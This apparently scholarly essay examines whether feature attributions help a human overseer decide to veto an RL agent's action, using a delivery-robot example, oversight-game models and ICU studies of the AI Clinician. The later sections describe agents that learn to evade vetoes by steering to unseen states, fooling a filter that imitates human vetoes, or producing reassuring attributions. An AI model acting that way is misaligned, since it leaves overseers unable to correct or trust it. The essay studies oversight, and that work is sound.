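Even if two methods agree, they may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for questions about how a small change in one feature would affect a model's output, such as whether the output would rise or whether it would change at all.

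The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency, the axiom that fixes the sum of the scores. A method is linear in the theorem's sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and the usual, marginal version of SHAP meet both conditions. The conditional version of SHAP is not linear when features depend on each other, because it gives the door a score even if the policy uses only the key.

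There are two further conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the reference values must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

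Under these conditions, any test that uses only the attribution must satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives 0.5 for both, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

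Suppose two cars decide whether to brake using one feature, the distance to the next car. Each brakes with probability 0.5 at 20 metres and with probability 0.3 on average over all reference distances. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for both cars. Yet at 19 metres, one car might be more likely to brake than at 20 metres, and the other less likely. The score only compares braking at 20 metres with the average, so it can't show what either car would do at 19 metres.

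This worst-case result shows that no test based on these scores works for every model, but a test might still work for most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with models that were not agents, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on almost all of these datasets. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but were also close to guessing on images.

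Despite the theorem, attributions can answer these questions for linear models, and gradients can answer them for sufficiently small changes. The theorem also doesn't apply to features with only two values, such as the robot's charge and parcel. Above all, the user can change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. By the paper's formula, five random queries would detect it with at least 92 per cent probability for one feature, but ten features that vary together would take about 20,000 queries.

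Querying a policy in this way shows how the agent would act in other states, but not what would happen after it acts.

### Averaging, training for agreement and checklists

Averaging the methods does not resolve their disagreement, because they measure different quantities. The four scores in Koenen and Wright's example average 1.25, which is not the answer to any of the questions in the table. Averaging makes sense for repeated estimates of one quantity, such as the robot's scores under different random orders.

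Another option is to average attributions over several models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, retraining a model with a different random seed can change which feature SHAP ranks first. The paper proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. Averaging over retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. The average could help a designer who wants to know what a training procedure tends to produce, but it may not describe the particular agent an overseer has to judge.

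*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different attribution methods agree about it. This gives the user a single explanation, but that explanation could still be wrong. The training also changes the model, so an agent already in service would have a new policy that needs its own safety tests.

Sarpong and Commey instead propose a checklist of ten items for anyone who reports an attribution:

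- **The question:** the model and the output explained, the definition of a feature, and the reference.
- **The method:** the coalition function or perturbation, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms satisfied, and the estimation error.
- **The evidence:** a randomisation check, measures of accuracy and stability, and the known failures that might apply.

A completed checklist would show that one study explained Q and another explained the advantage, or that one used black patches and another used a blur, but not which choice was right. Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist for predictive models, so it has no item for the discount factor or for the policy that produced the reference states, both of which can change an agent's attribution scores.

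### Choosing a method by its task

The attribution method that does best on a benchmark may not be the best one for a given agent. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on image classifiers, using six types of network and four datasets, by removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. The ranking of the methods often changed with the network, the dataset and the order of removal, although it stayed much the same across different stages of a single training run. The paper combines the results into one overall ranking, but the top method may still do badly on a particular model. Testing the methods on the agent in question is safer.

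Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely before choosing a method. The Atari benchmark partly supports this, as Huber and colleagues suggest SARFA for explaining the choice of action and occlusion or RISE for explaining the state value. But the analyst must still decide how to hide pixels, and defining the task may not help much with that.

The depot overseer has to compare the robot going now with charging first, and the difference in value between these options depends only on its charge. Attribution methods could all agree that the parcel matters and still direct her attention to the wrong feature.

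## What an overseer needs to know to veto an action

The overseer at the depot can let the robot go or make it charge first. A veto blocks the proposed action and replaces it with a fallback. Researchers have long used this arrangement to keep agents safe during training. In *Trial without Error* (2017), a person sees each action before it reaches the environment and replaces any catastrophic one with a safe one.

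A veto is therefore a choice between two actions, and what matters is the difference in their value. If a is the proposed action and b the fallback, the value gap is

$$D(s) = Q_H(s,a) - Q_H(s,b)$$

where Q_H is the expected return judged by the overseer's objective, which may differ from the reward the agent learned from. When the charge is low and the parcel urgent, the gap is −10 − 6 = −16 without a charger on the route and 10 − 6 = +4 with one.

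The gap depends on the fallback as much as on the proposed action. If the only alternative to going were to abandon the parcel and lose 20 points, going would be better even without a charger.

Whether the overseer should veto also depends on what she can do later. Suppose the two versions of the route are equally likely, and she will learn which one is real one step after departure. If she can then recall the robot to charge, which loses 1 point, letting it go is worth 10 points with a charger and 5 without. The average is 7.5, compared with 6 for an immediate veto. Without the recall, letting it go is worth 0 on average.

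### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. The state it halts in matters because a robot that stops in the middle of a road may cause more harm than one that finishes its trip.

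The article mentions interpretation tools but does not specify what an explanation must contain. An attribution could help an overseer understand a system's limitations without helping her decide whether to override a particular action.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. Under *Article 113* of the Act, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set these dates and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, extended the earlier deadlines.

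### The argument

The case against using behaviour attribution to decide on a veto has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A veto is right when the value gap is negative and wrong when it is positive.
2. An explanation can improve the overseer's decision only if it varies with the value gap.
3. Behaviour attribution can be the same in two environments where the gap has opposite signs.
4. Behaviour attribution alone therefore cannot guide the veto.

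The delivery robot's route with a charger and its route without one are such a pair of environments. In both, the parcel has an attribution score of +0.5 and the battery charge has a score of 0, but the overseer should block the action in one and allow it in the other.

The argument holds even if the attribution is accurate. These scores correctly describe how the robot chooses, and a better estimate of them would not help the overseer. An attribution may still help when combined with other knowledge, or inform a different decision.

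### How much an explanation can be worth

Decision theory measures the value of information by how much it improves the best available choice. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this measure to explanations. For an explanation z and a decision d, which here is to allow or to veto, the value is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_d \mathbb{E}[u(d) \mid z]\Bigr] - \max_d \mathbb{E}[u(d)]$$

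where u is the return by the overseer's objective. The first term is the expected return if she sees the explanation and then makes the best choice. The second is the expected return of the best choice without it.

Suppose the overseer thinks the route is equally likely to have a charger or not. Letting the robot go is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, so without more information she should veto and get 6. If she knew whether the route had a charger, she would veto when it didn't and get 6, and let the robot go when it did and get 10, for an average of 8. An explanation can therefore be worth at most 8 − 6 = 2 points.

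The limit depends on what she already believes.

| Probability that there is no charger | Expected return of going | Best choice without more information | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | Allow | 0.8 |
| 20% | 6 | Either | 3.2 |
| 50% | 0 | Veto | 2 |
| 90% | −8 | Veto | 0.4 |

Information is most valuable at 20 per cent, where the two choices are equally good. An overseer who is already fairly sure has little to gain from any explanation.

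An explanation can also vary with the gap and still be useless to the overseer. Suppose a charger is equally likely to be present or absent, and a forecast of which is right 80 per cent of the time. When the forecast reports a charger, the expected return of going rises to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which only equals the return of the veto. A forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time would raise the overseer's average return by 1 point. The second premise is therefore a minimum requirement, and a useful explanation must vary with the gap strongly enough to change the decision.

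The next table compares the three kinds of attribution with the gap itself, at even odds. The last column is for a robot that always goes, regardless of its charge or parcel.

| Shown to the overseer | Without a charger | With a charger | Value | Value if the robot always goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour attribution | Charge 0, parcel +0.5 | Charge 0, parcel +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome attribution | Charge 0, parcel −8 | Charge 0, parcel +2 | 2 | 0 |
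| Prediction attribution | Charge −7.5, parcel −5.5 | Charge 0, parcel +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value gap | −16 | +4 | 2 | 2 |

Outcome attribution is worth the full 2 points for the original robot because the parcel's score changes sign. But computing it takes the same simulations that would give the gap directly. With only two actions, the earlier formula linking outcome scores to behaviour scores reduces to the behaviour score for the proposed action multiplied by the value gap:

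$$\phi_i^{\text{outcome}} = \phi_i^{\text{behaviour}}(a)\, D(s)$$

An overseer who saw only the outcome score would have to divide it by the behaviour score to recover the gap, which is the number she needs. If a feature made the robot less likely to go, the feature's outcome score would be positive exactly when going was a mistake. For a robot that always goes, every behaviour score is zero, so she cannot recover the gap from the explanation.

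Prediction attribution works for both robots here if the estimate of V is accurate for the actual route, but then V alone, −10 or +10, is enough to decide. V can mislead if the fallback is something the robot never does on its own, such as handing the parcel to a human driver. If the driver were unavailable, the right decision might change even though V and its attribution would stay the same.

### Explanations computed from what the overseer already has

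Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove more generally that an explanation computed only from the input features and the model's output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. She knows how features, outputs and real outcomes are related, and has taken into account everything the explanation is computed from. This result does not apply to outcome attribution, which also uses returns from the environment.

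One study measures information by how much its ideal use would improve the expected score of a decision. In its example, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy scores 0.5. On hospital data, ideal use of the patient's information would raise the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score the doctor could expect without that information. SHAP and LIME explanations, used on their own, conveyed less of this information than similar past cases did, and even the past cases conveyed much less than the full record.

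People are not ideal decision-makers, so an explanation can still help them use information they already have. An overseer with a crowded screen may overlook the battery reading, and highlighting the charge would remind her to check it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore measure the benefit to real users separately, by comparing their decisions with and without the explanation. The robot's behaviour attribution would be a poor reminder, though, because it highlights the parcel instead of the charge.

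### When the policy is evidence about the environment

The robot in the example has the same policy in both versions of its environment by assumption. In practice, an agent learns its policy from the consequences of its actions, so the policy may contain evidence about those consequences. A robot trained on a route without a charger should have learned not to leave with a low charge. If the robot proposes to leave with a low charge, that is a reason to think the route has a charger.

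An attribution can show how far to trust this reasoning. Suppose half of all delivery robots have learned the best policy for their own route, while the other half go if and only if the parcel is urgent. Both kinds are equally likely to work on a route with a charger. The best policy on a route with a charger is always to go, and on a route without one it is to go only when the battery charge is high.

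The overseer sees a robot with a low charge and an urgent parcel propose to go. This rules out a well-trained robot on a route without a charger. Three equally likely cases remain, and the route has a charger in two of them. Going is therefore worth 3.3 points on average, so she should still veto it.

Now she looks at the behaviour attribution. If the parcel scores +0.5, the robot is badly trained, its proposal is no evidence of a charger, and the veto is right. If both scores are zero, the robot always goes, which here means it has learned the best policy for a route with a charger, so she can allow the trip and get 10 points. Over the three cases she averages (10 + 6 + 6)/3 = 7.3 points, so the attribution has added 1.3 points.

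This is a real exception to the argument, but it depends on how the badly trained robots behave. If half of them always go instead of following the parcel, two scores of zero leave only a 75 per cent chance of a charger. Going is then worth 5, and the veto is right whatever the attribution scores are. The overseer could also have got the same evidence by asking what the robot would do in each of its four states.

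Behaviour scores also depend on how often the agent visits each state, as in the key-and-door example, and the consequences of its actions can change those frequencies. If stranded robots cause a backlog, so that three-quarters of parcels are urgent on the route without a charger and half are urgent on the route with one, the parcel scores +0.25 on the first route and +0.5 on the second. An overseer who knew this could use the scores to tell the routes apart, but counting the urgent parcels would be easier.

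### When the agent knows more than the overseer

Sometimes the agent has the information that the overseer lacks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors have detected a partly collapsed shelf bracket that the human operator on the floor cannot see.

If the bracket is sound, the grasp will most likely result in a fast pick, and the expected payoff is +430. If the bracket is damaged, the stack has a 70 per cent chance of toppling, the item has a 20 per cent chance of falling, and the expected payoff is −840. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the bracket is damaged. Her expected payoff from the grasp is therefore 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she does not intervene. She would intervene only if she put the chance of damage above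 about 34 per cent.

If the overseer always knew the state of the bracket, she would stop the hazardous grasps, and her expected payoff would rise from 49 to 0.7 × 430 = 301 points. The information is therefore worth 252 points, about five times the expected payoff without it.

A behaviour attribution of the proposal would give her none of these points. In Tong's model, the proposal comes from a fixed policy that does not depend on the bracket, so the attribution would be the same whether or not the bracket was sound. The robot's knowledge affects only a separate choice, whether to act at once or ask the operator first.

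Whether asking helps depends on how the operator interprets it. If she sticks to her estimate of 30 per cent, she approves the grasp even when the robot asks. Asking loses 100 points, so the robot does better not to ask, and the stack probably topples. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator can infer the danger from the request alone and stop the grasp, without an account of the policy's inputs. But in the model, the robot and the operator want the same outcome, and a robot with other goals might not ask.

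### Whose objective and whose estimates

An overseer can rely on the agent's Q-values for the proposed action and the fallback to decide on a veto only if those values are accurate and measure what the overseer cares about. If the charger on the route closes after training, the robot may still estimate +10 for setting out with a low charge when the true value is −10. A feature attribution would show how much each input contributed to that estimate, but not that the estimate is wrong.

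The reward may also leave out something the overseer cares about. For instance, a stranded robot might block a fire exit, and a reward based only on deliveries would not account for this. The robot's Q-values could then be perfectly accurate for that reward and still have the wrong sign for the overseer's decision.

Tong deals with the difference in objectives by separating the probability of each outcome, which the robot supplies, from its value, which the operator supplies. The expected payoff is the sum of each probability multiplied by its value. Another operator might value a fast pick at 100 points instead of 500. With the same 30 per cent chance of a hazard, her expected payoff would be −175, and she would stop the grasp. An agent that reported these probabilities could serve both operators, while a single Q-value would suit at most one of them.

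### Oversight without explanations

Some formal models of oversight leave out explanations. Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), in which the agent either acts or asks at each step, and the human either trusts it or oversees. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks, so this power is weaker than the veto at the depot.

Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human does not lose, provided that the agent's and the human's interests are linked in a particular way and the human does not benefit from the asking itself. Giving both the same reward is enough, but then the result is immediate, since whatever benefits one benefits the other.

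The model was tested in a grid world where lava had appeared on the agent's usual paths after training. The simulated overseer knew which moves would enter the lava but not where the agent was going, and it replaced unsafe moves with random safe ones. After the agent and overseer had trained in the game, they intervened at about 28 per cent of steps, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava.

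This overseer needed no explanation of the policy because someone had already specified which actions were unsafe in each state. Such a list is easy to write when the danger is one step away. To write one for the delivery robot, someone would first have to find out what happens five steps after departure. In a second experiment, with agents that use software tools, a language model played the human, so neither test shows how people would behave.

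Another approach compares the proposed action with a fallback directly. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use several automatic overseers, each of which gives every action a score. The penalty for an action a is the total difference from the scores of the fallback b:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \lvert q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,b)\rvert$$

The agent scores each action by its own standard, subtracts the penalty multiplied by a caution factor, and picks the action with the highest result. The factor rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target. This guarantee holds even if circumstances change, as long as a high enough caution factor leads to safe actions.

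The penalty resembles the value gap but ignores its sign, so an action that every overseer rates far better than the fallback gets the same penalty as one they rate far worse. The guarantee also concerns an average over many decisions, so the person at the depot can't use it to judge the robot in front of her. The caution factor can respond only after a delivery has failed, and other robots may have left by then.

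### What happens after the veto

The fallback's value depends on what the agent does next. Charging first solves the robot's problem because the battery is full when it leaves. If the fallback were only to wait one step, a fixed policy would face the same low charge and urgent parcel and propose to go again. Waiting would then be worth −10, the same as going, unless the overseer blocked every attempt, in which case the parcel would never leave.

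An agent that is still learning may also repeat a blocked action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that methods with the same objective as Q-learning learn the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Such an agent does not learn to avoid actions that get vetoed, but it also does not learn to work around the veto.

Other training methods do account for interventions. An agent trained to maximise the reward it actually receives, as in evolution strategies, has an incentive to avoid vetoes that reduce its reward. It might steer towards states where the overseer can't see it, or choose actions that don't attract her attention. Langlois and Everitt point to an agent in the *Trial without Error* experiments that learned to produce inputs that fooled a filter trained to imitate the human's vetoes.

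If an agent's training rewards it for getting actions approved, and the overseer approves actions with reassuring attributions, then training also rewards the agent for producing reassuring attributions. Langlois and Everitt describe a similar case, in which a policy might learn to look interpretable to a supervisor who inspects it.

Small losses from frequent vetoes can add up to a large one. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati show that if every replacement action loses at most ε compared with the original policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.1 points per veto could total 10 points. If the fallback is to shut the agent down, this bound holds only when shutting down is nearly as good as continuing.

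### Vetoing an action or withdrawing the policy

An overseer may also have to decide whether the robot should stay in service. A behaviour attribution can be more useful for that decision than for deciding whether to veto a single proposed action.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs before they cause harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone redesigns or retrains the system. In its medical example, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-written report for one patient. A system designer provides systemic oversight by following the system's performance over many cases and eventually retraining it. Different people, with different information, may do the two jobs.

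If the overseer knows that the route has no charger, she doesn't need an explanation to block a robot that proposes to leave with a low charge. But the charge's score of zero suggests that the robot ignores its battery and will propose to leave whenever a parcel is urgent. She can now estimate the policy's value over all its trips, assuming the four combinations of charge and parcel are equally likely.

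| Arrangement without a charger on the route | Average return per trip |
|---|---|
| Robot acts without oversight | 3 |
| Robot always charges first | 6 |
| Overseer blocks every departure with a low charge | 7 |
| New policy that goes only when the charge is high | 8 |

The robot should not work unsupervised, since even a machine that always charged first would do better. The overseer could keep the robot and review its departures, which make up half of all trips. But if each review takes time worth more than 2 points, this is worse than making the robot always charge first. Because the fault is regular, an automatic rule that blocks departures at low charge would achieve the same 7 points without her. Retraining the robot would be better still.

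A score of zero in one state does not always prove that the agent ignores a feature. If a robot always takes the same action in a given state, this particular zero is conclusive. But suppose a robot with an urgent parcel always goes when its charge is low and goes two times in three when its charge is high. With a routine parcel, it always goes when its charge is high and never goes when its charge is low. Learning that the charge is low lowers the probability of going by 1/6 if the parcel is unknown and raises it by 1/6 if the parcel is known to be urgent. These effects cancel, so the charge scores zero, although it entirely determines whether the robot goes with a routine parcel. An engineer should therefore test a policy in other states before withdrawing it.

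Explanations can be informative when the question is about the model itself. In one demonstration, Guo, Ustun and Hullman asked whether a text classifier's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed the network's internal features that mattered most for an output, and the top three contained nearly all the information available for answering the question. A language model acting as the auditor used little of that information, and its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five.

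Reviewing single actions also takes a lot of attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists the tasks of a person who approves an agent's actions, including judging each decision as an expert, anticipating unintended outcomes and keeping track of a plan with many steps. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats this attention as a limited resource. In its model, a system that refers 500 actions a day to a tired reviewer can produce worse results than one that refers five. The model uses real risk scores for the actions but a simulated reviewer.

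Under the value-of-information rule for using this budget, an overseer reviews an action only if the benefit of the review outweighs the effort it takes. At the depot, the overseer would review uncertain departures with a low charge, but never departures with a high charge, since going is then the better action on either route. Choosing cases by the robot's behaviour attribution would select the wrong ones, because it gives the parcel +0.5 in every urgent departure, whatever the charge.

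## How doctors and users judge AI actions they can refuse

Researchers have run few experiments on how people use the power to refuse an agent's actions. In those closest to the depot overseer's situation, intensive care doctors judged advice from the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning policy that recommends drug doses.

### A policy for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors traditionally give fluids first and add vasopressors if the blood pressure stays too low, but they still disagree about the right balance. Organs can fail from too little treatment, which can leave them without enough blood, or from too much fluid.

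Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston and divided each patient's treatment into four-hour steps. At each step, the system assigns the patient to one of 750 states (groups of patients with similar measurements) and chooses one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward is positive if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and negative if not. The records cover up to 72 hours per patient, so a single reward can follow as many as 18 decisions, most of them made months earlier.

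Trying an untested policy on patients would have been dangerous, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value from past cases. Their method averages the outcomes of recorded patients, giving more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. On a scale from −100 to 100, the policy scored 84.5 and the doctors' treatment scored 56.9. Critics have questioned this kind of estimate, partly because the policy's recommendations often differ from what doctors think is right.

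The AI Clinician only recommends doses, so the fallback is whatever the doctor would prescribe instead. The value gap is the difference in expected survival between the two prescriptions. This gap was known at the depot, but nobody knows it in sepsis, and a doctor who refuses the advice will not find out whether the patient would have done better with it.

Researchers can more easily agree on doses that are clearly dangerous. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazards, such as giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. In 984,269 recorded decisions, doctors created one of these hazards 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. Retraining it with an immediate penalty for hazardous doses reduced the number to 18,929. Even these definitions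 are uncertain, because doctors have no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure.

### Doses with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested whether an explanation changes how closely doctors follow the AI Clinician. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors on a computer for 16 patients each. After four practice cases, the doctors saw each patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different additions, so the researchers could measure how much each addition changed the average dose.

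| Information added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid dose (ml/hr) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Both versions of the AI advice had a statistically significant effect, while other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation made almost no difference. Doctors took about as long with it (83 seconds per patient) as without it (79 seconds).

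The explanation listed the five measurements that were closest to the average for the patient's state. This is a kind of feature importance, but it explains why the system put the patient in that state, not why it recommended those doses. If the policy had recommended the opposite treatment for everyone in that state, the list would have been the same. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how doctors would use an accurate behaviour attribution, and even less about how they would use an attribution of the return. It does test a simple kind of explanation that is common in medical research.

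After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average rating of 2.22, and senior doctors gave 1.97. Neither these ratings nor a doctor's attitude to AI predicted how closely the doctor followed the explained advice. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that doctors' own reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

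A shift in dose also measures only how much the advice influenced doctors. Without a known best dose, the study can't show whether the advice improved prescriptions, or whether an explanation that moved doctors further would have been a good thing. The small difference between 90 and 85 doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was willing to change their mind.

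### Stopping unsafe doses

In a later experiment, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor examined six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers then asked each doctor directly whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

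The researchers wrote the advice themselves, rather than taking it from the AI Clinician, to control its quality. They made it safe for four patients and unsafe for two. Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. If asking for a senior colleague's opinion also counts as catching the error, the figure for unsafe advice rises to 92 per cent. Since safe cases were twice as common as unsafe ones, about two in five vetoes blocked safe advice. Nobody knows whether the doctors' own doses were better, so it is unclear whether these vetoes did any harm.

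Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for senior doctors. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop the unsafe treatment then agreed to let it go ahead.

These results are encouraging, but an experienced doctor could recognise the unsafe doses at once. A policy with a delayed reward can also make mistakes in which every dose looks normal but the sequence makes the patient less likely to survive. The experiment did not include such cases, which would be hard to construct without knowing the best treatment.

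It also can't show whether explanations helped the doctors catch the errors, because every recommendation came with four explanations. One described in words how much higher the recommended action's Q-value was than those of the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important features and the three most influential training examples.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used the doctors' gaze as indirect evidence. Nineteen of the 38 doctors had usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Their eyes rested on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times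 with safe advice, but this difference was not statistically significant. The doctors also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice.

Nagendran and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that explanations protect doctors from bad advice. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because attention to the explanations rose by about a quarter and, as they acknowledge, their sample was too small to rule out a real effect. A doctor might also reject an absurd dose without needing to read why the system chose it.

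A more basic problem with the design is that each patient's four explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They could not reflect the value gap, so doctors could learn little from them. At most, a doctor might have noticed that an explanation fitted the recommended dose badly. A fairer test would vary the advice and the quality of the explanation separately and include a group with no explanation.

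The doctors nevertheless rated the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, much higher than in the earlier experiment. Their rating of each of the four types did not correlate with how often they had looked at that type.

### Accepting part of the advice

Both experiments recorded what doctors prescribed but not how they reached the decision. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from hospital records. They retrained the AI Clinician on newer data and chose cases where its advice differed from what most doctors had done.

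Each clinician treated one patient without AI advice, one with a written recommendation, one with a SHAP chart added and one with a chart of five alternative treatments. The last chart ranked the treatments by Q-value and showed how often doctors had chosen each for similar patients.

The clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42 per cent of cases, whichever version of the advice they saw, and in 33 per cent of cases without any advice. But they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the written recommendation alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. Every clinician saw the four versions in the same order, so the ratings may have risen partly because the clinicians grew used to the system.

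The recordings revealed four ways of using the advice:

- **Ignoring it:** seven clinicians made every decision themselves.
- **Negotiating:** twelve accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected or postponed others.
- **Considering it:** three either followed a recommendation completely or overrode it, depending on how sure they were.
- **Relying on it:** two accepted at least part of the advice every time.

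In 14 of their 36 decisions with AI advice, the negotiators agreed with the AI about fluids or about vasopressors but not both. Others changed the amount or the timing. One clinician, for example, agreed that a patient might need vasopressors but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another objected that the recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her".

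Negotiation makes the AI's estimates harder to use. The Q-value of a recommendation applies only if the clinician gives both doses and then follows the AI Clinician's policy. If the clinician gives only the fluids and makes a fresh decision two hours later, the Q-value no longer describes the treatment the patient receives. A study that counts only acceptances and refusals would also misclassify the decision.

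Postponing a decision can still be sensible. The clinicians did not want to commit to a risky treatment for four hours when they could give some fluid and see how the patient responded. Eleven said they would gather more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to check whether more fluid would help. The depot overseer has a similar option if she can let the robot leave and recall it one step later.

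The SHAP chart could not help much with these choices because, like the explanation in the 2023 experiment, it explained only the patient's state. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the 750 states to predict whether a patient belonged to it, then applied SHAP to the classifier. One clinician asked why low urea in the blood would be a reason to give fluids and not vasopressors, and rejected the advice. The chart showed how the urea level helped assign the patient to a state, but not which treatment worked best for patients in that state.

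Several clinicians found the chart of alternative treatments more persuasive because it compared possible actions. But it did not raise agreement with the AI either. With 24 decisions for each version, the study could detect only large differences.

### Why results on diagnosis may not carry over

Clinicians can read SHAP values correctly. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians a diagnostic tool's results for real, anonymised patients. The participants interpreted the marginal SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments and said every time that the values improved their understanding of how the tool had reached its result. All 30 preferred the display with SHAP values.

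This suggests that difficulty reading feature scores doesn't fully explain why explanations had a weak effect in the treatment studies. But Watson and colleagues measured comprehension and preference, not whether SHAP values led to better decisions. That calls for caution, because in the AI Clinician experiments, doctors' opinions of an explanation predicted neither their prescriptions nor their attention.

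Even if SHAP values did improve diagnoses, they might not improve treatment. A diagnostic tool estimates something that is already true or false, or soon will be, and SHAP values explain the estimate the clinician has to judge. If a high score depends mainly on one blood test, the clinician can check that test for errors or consider other causes for its result.

Recommending a treatment requires comparing how the patient would fare under each option. A patient could have the same abnormal blood test whether more fluid would save her or harm her, so knowing that the test influenced the recommendation does not show which dose is better. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that the clinician also has to consider how earlier treatments produced the patient's present condition and how later ones will affect the outcome.

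Doctors also get less useful feedback on a treatment policy than on a diagnostic tool. A doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis will often discover the mistake and can learn when to distrust the tool. Survival after 90 days depends on the illness and many other decisions, so doctors can learn very little from it about whether one dose of fluid helped. They may therefore use a treatment policy for years without learning which of its recommendations to refuse.

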